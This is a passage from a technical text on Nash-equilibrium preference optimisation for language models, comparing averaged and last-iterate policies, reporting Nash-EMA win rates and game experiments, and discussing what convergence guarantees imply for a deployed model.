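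Wu, Viano and colleagues average occupancy measures for this reason. The guarantees for MPO and OMPO apply to the policy

π_out(a|s) = Σ_t d_t(s,a) / Σ_t Σ_a' d_t(s,a'),

where d_t is the occupancy measure of the policy at update t, given the prompt. Each policy's choice at a state counts in proportion to how often that policy reaches the state, which is how U gets its probability of 0.91. But the version of MPO that trains language models returns the last policy, so its benchmark scores are not a test of the guarantee.

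The same distinction applies within a single response when tokens are the actions. Averaging the next-token distributions of several checkpoints is state-by-state averaging. To average their distributions over whole responses, a developer must either generate the entire response with one randomly chosen checkpoint or weight each checkpoint's next-token distribution by the probability that it would have generated the text so far.

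### Averaged parameters in practice

Nash-EMA, which Munos and colleagues tested alongside Nash-MD, imitates fictitious play without storing old models. The policy trains against an opponent whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. After training, a developer can keep either the last policy or the averaged one. The table gives win rates in the summarisation experiment described earlier, with the same judge and margin of error.

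| Decay | Policy kept | Against the reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Last | 97.0 | 46.8 | 44.5 |
| 0.999 | Averaged | 97.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| 0.9995 | Last | 96.1 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| 0.9995 | Averaged | 98.0 | 51.0 | 48.8 |

The averaged policy won 48.0% of the time against the final policy at a decay of 0.999, and 65.9% at 0.9995. The pattern was the same under the preference model used in training, with win rates of 44.8% and 62.7% after KL terms. Averaging therefore made little difference in the first run but improved on a weak final policy in the second. Two runs are too few to tell whether the higher decay, which gives earlier policies more weight, caused this.

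Munos and colleagues conclude that all four policies did worse than RLHF and the better Nash-MD policies, and suggest that averaged parameters may be a poor substitute for a true mixture. But the averaged policy at 0.9995 matched RLHF within the margin of error. The results may be better evidence about training against a slow-moving opponent than about which policy to keep.

More recent evidence from games favours keeping the averaged policy. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained small networks by self-play on nine variants of rock–paper–scissors and two card games, for which they could compute exploitability exactly. A KL penalty pulled each policy towards an EMA of its own parameters instead of the usual uniform policy. Over 24 runs per game, the averaged policy was less exploitable than the last one in seven games and equal in two, though the difference was statistically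 significant in only four. In the variant with the largest difference, exploitability was 0.105 for the averaged policy and 0.280 for the last one.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit in a far larger real-time strategy game with hidden information. They had the averaged and last policies play 500 games at each of 39 points in three long runs. The average was weaker for the first few thousand iterations because it still contained much of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 it was ahead at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000 its lead had fallen to 32 points, or about 55% of games won. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and retains responses to strategies that the current policy no longer meets.

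The second explanation applies only to games, but the first applies to any noisy training run. *Training for the Model You Return* (Au and Block, 2026) reports that many language-model pipelines already return an average, such as an exponential moving average (EMA), even though their training involves no game. A stronger averaged policy is therefore not evidence that training was circling.

### What a guarantee says about the shipped model

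A guarantee about the average policy applies if the developer stores the checkpoints and draws one at random for each conversation. Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical for language models because of the storage and computation it requires. Shipping a single randomly chosen checkpoint requires less of both but gives a much weaker guarantee. Its expected win rate against an opponent fixed in advance equals that of the average policy, but an opponent that adapts to the shipped model can exploit that checkpoint, just as paper beats rock.

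A developer could instead train a single model to imitate the mixture by sampling whole conversations from randomly chosen checkpoints and fitting the new model to them. With enough data and capacity, this recovers the occupancy average, because each checkpoint contributes examples of a state in proportion to how often it reaches that state. If the new model assigns every set of conversations a probability within 0.05 of the mixture's, its exploitability is at most 0.05 higher than the mixture's.

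A last-iterate guarantee applies directly to the deployed model, but it usually bounds KL(π*, π_T), the divergence between the penalised equilibrium π* and the final policy π_T. By Pinsker's inequality, an opponent's win rate against π_T can exceed its win rate against π* by at most √(KL/2). A bound of 0.02 nats limits this increase to 10 percentage points, but a bound of 0.5 nats rules out nothing because it allows an increase of 50 points.

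Even the exact equilibrium is safe only against opponents that also pay the KL penalty. An opponent that ignores the penalty and always gives response y can beat π* with probability up to

1/2 + β · log( 1 / π_ref(y) ).

At β = 0.008, the limit is 66% for a response with probability e^(−20) under the reference, and it exceeds 100% for much rarer responses.

Neither kind of guarantee covers a model with averaged parameters or a checkpoint chosen for its test results. In each round, for example, the self-play method *S-SPPO* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the best average win rate on held-out prompts, according to a small preference model. The developer can then claim only the win rates measured against the opponents in the test.

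Such measurements can still show that a policy is far from equilibrium, because the amount by which any opponent's win rate exceeds one half is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. In the Nash-EMA experiment, the last policy at a decay of 0.9995 lost to its average 65.9% of the time, so its exploitability under that judge, without KL terms, was at least about 0.16. Failing to find such an opponent is weaker evidence that a policy is near equilibrium, since a stronger opponent may exist that nobody has trained.
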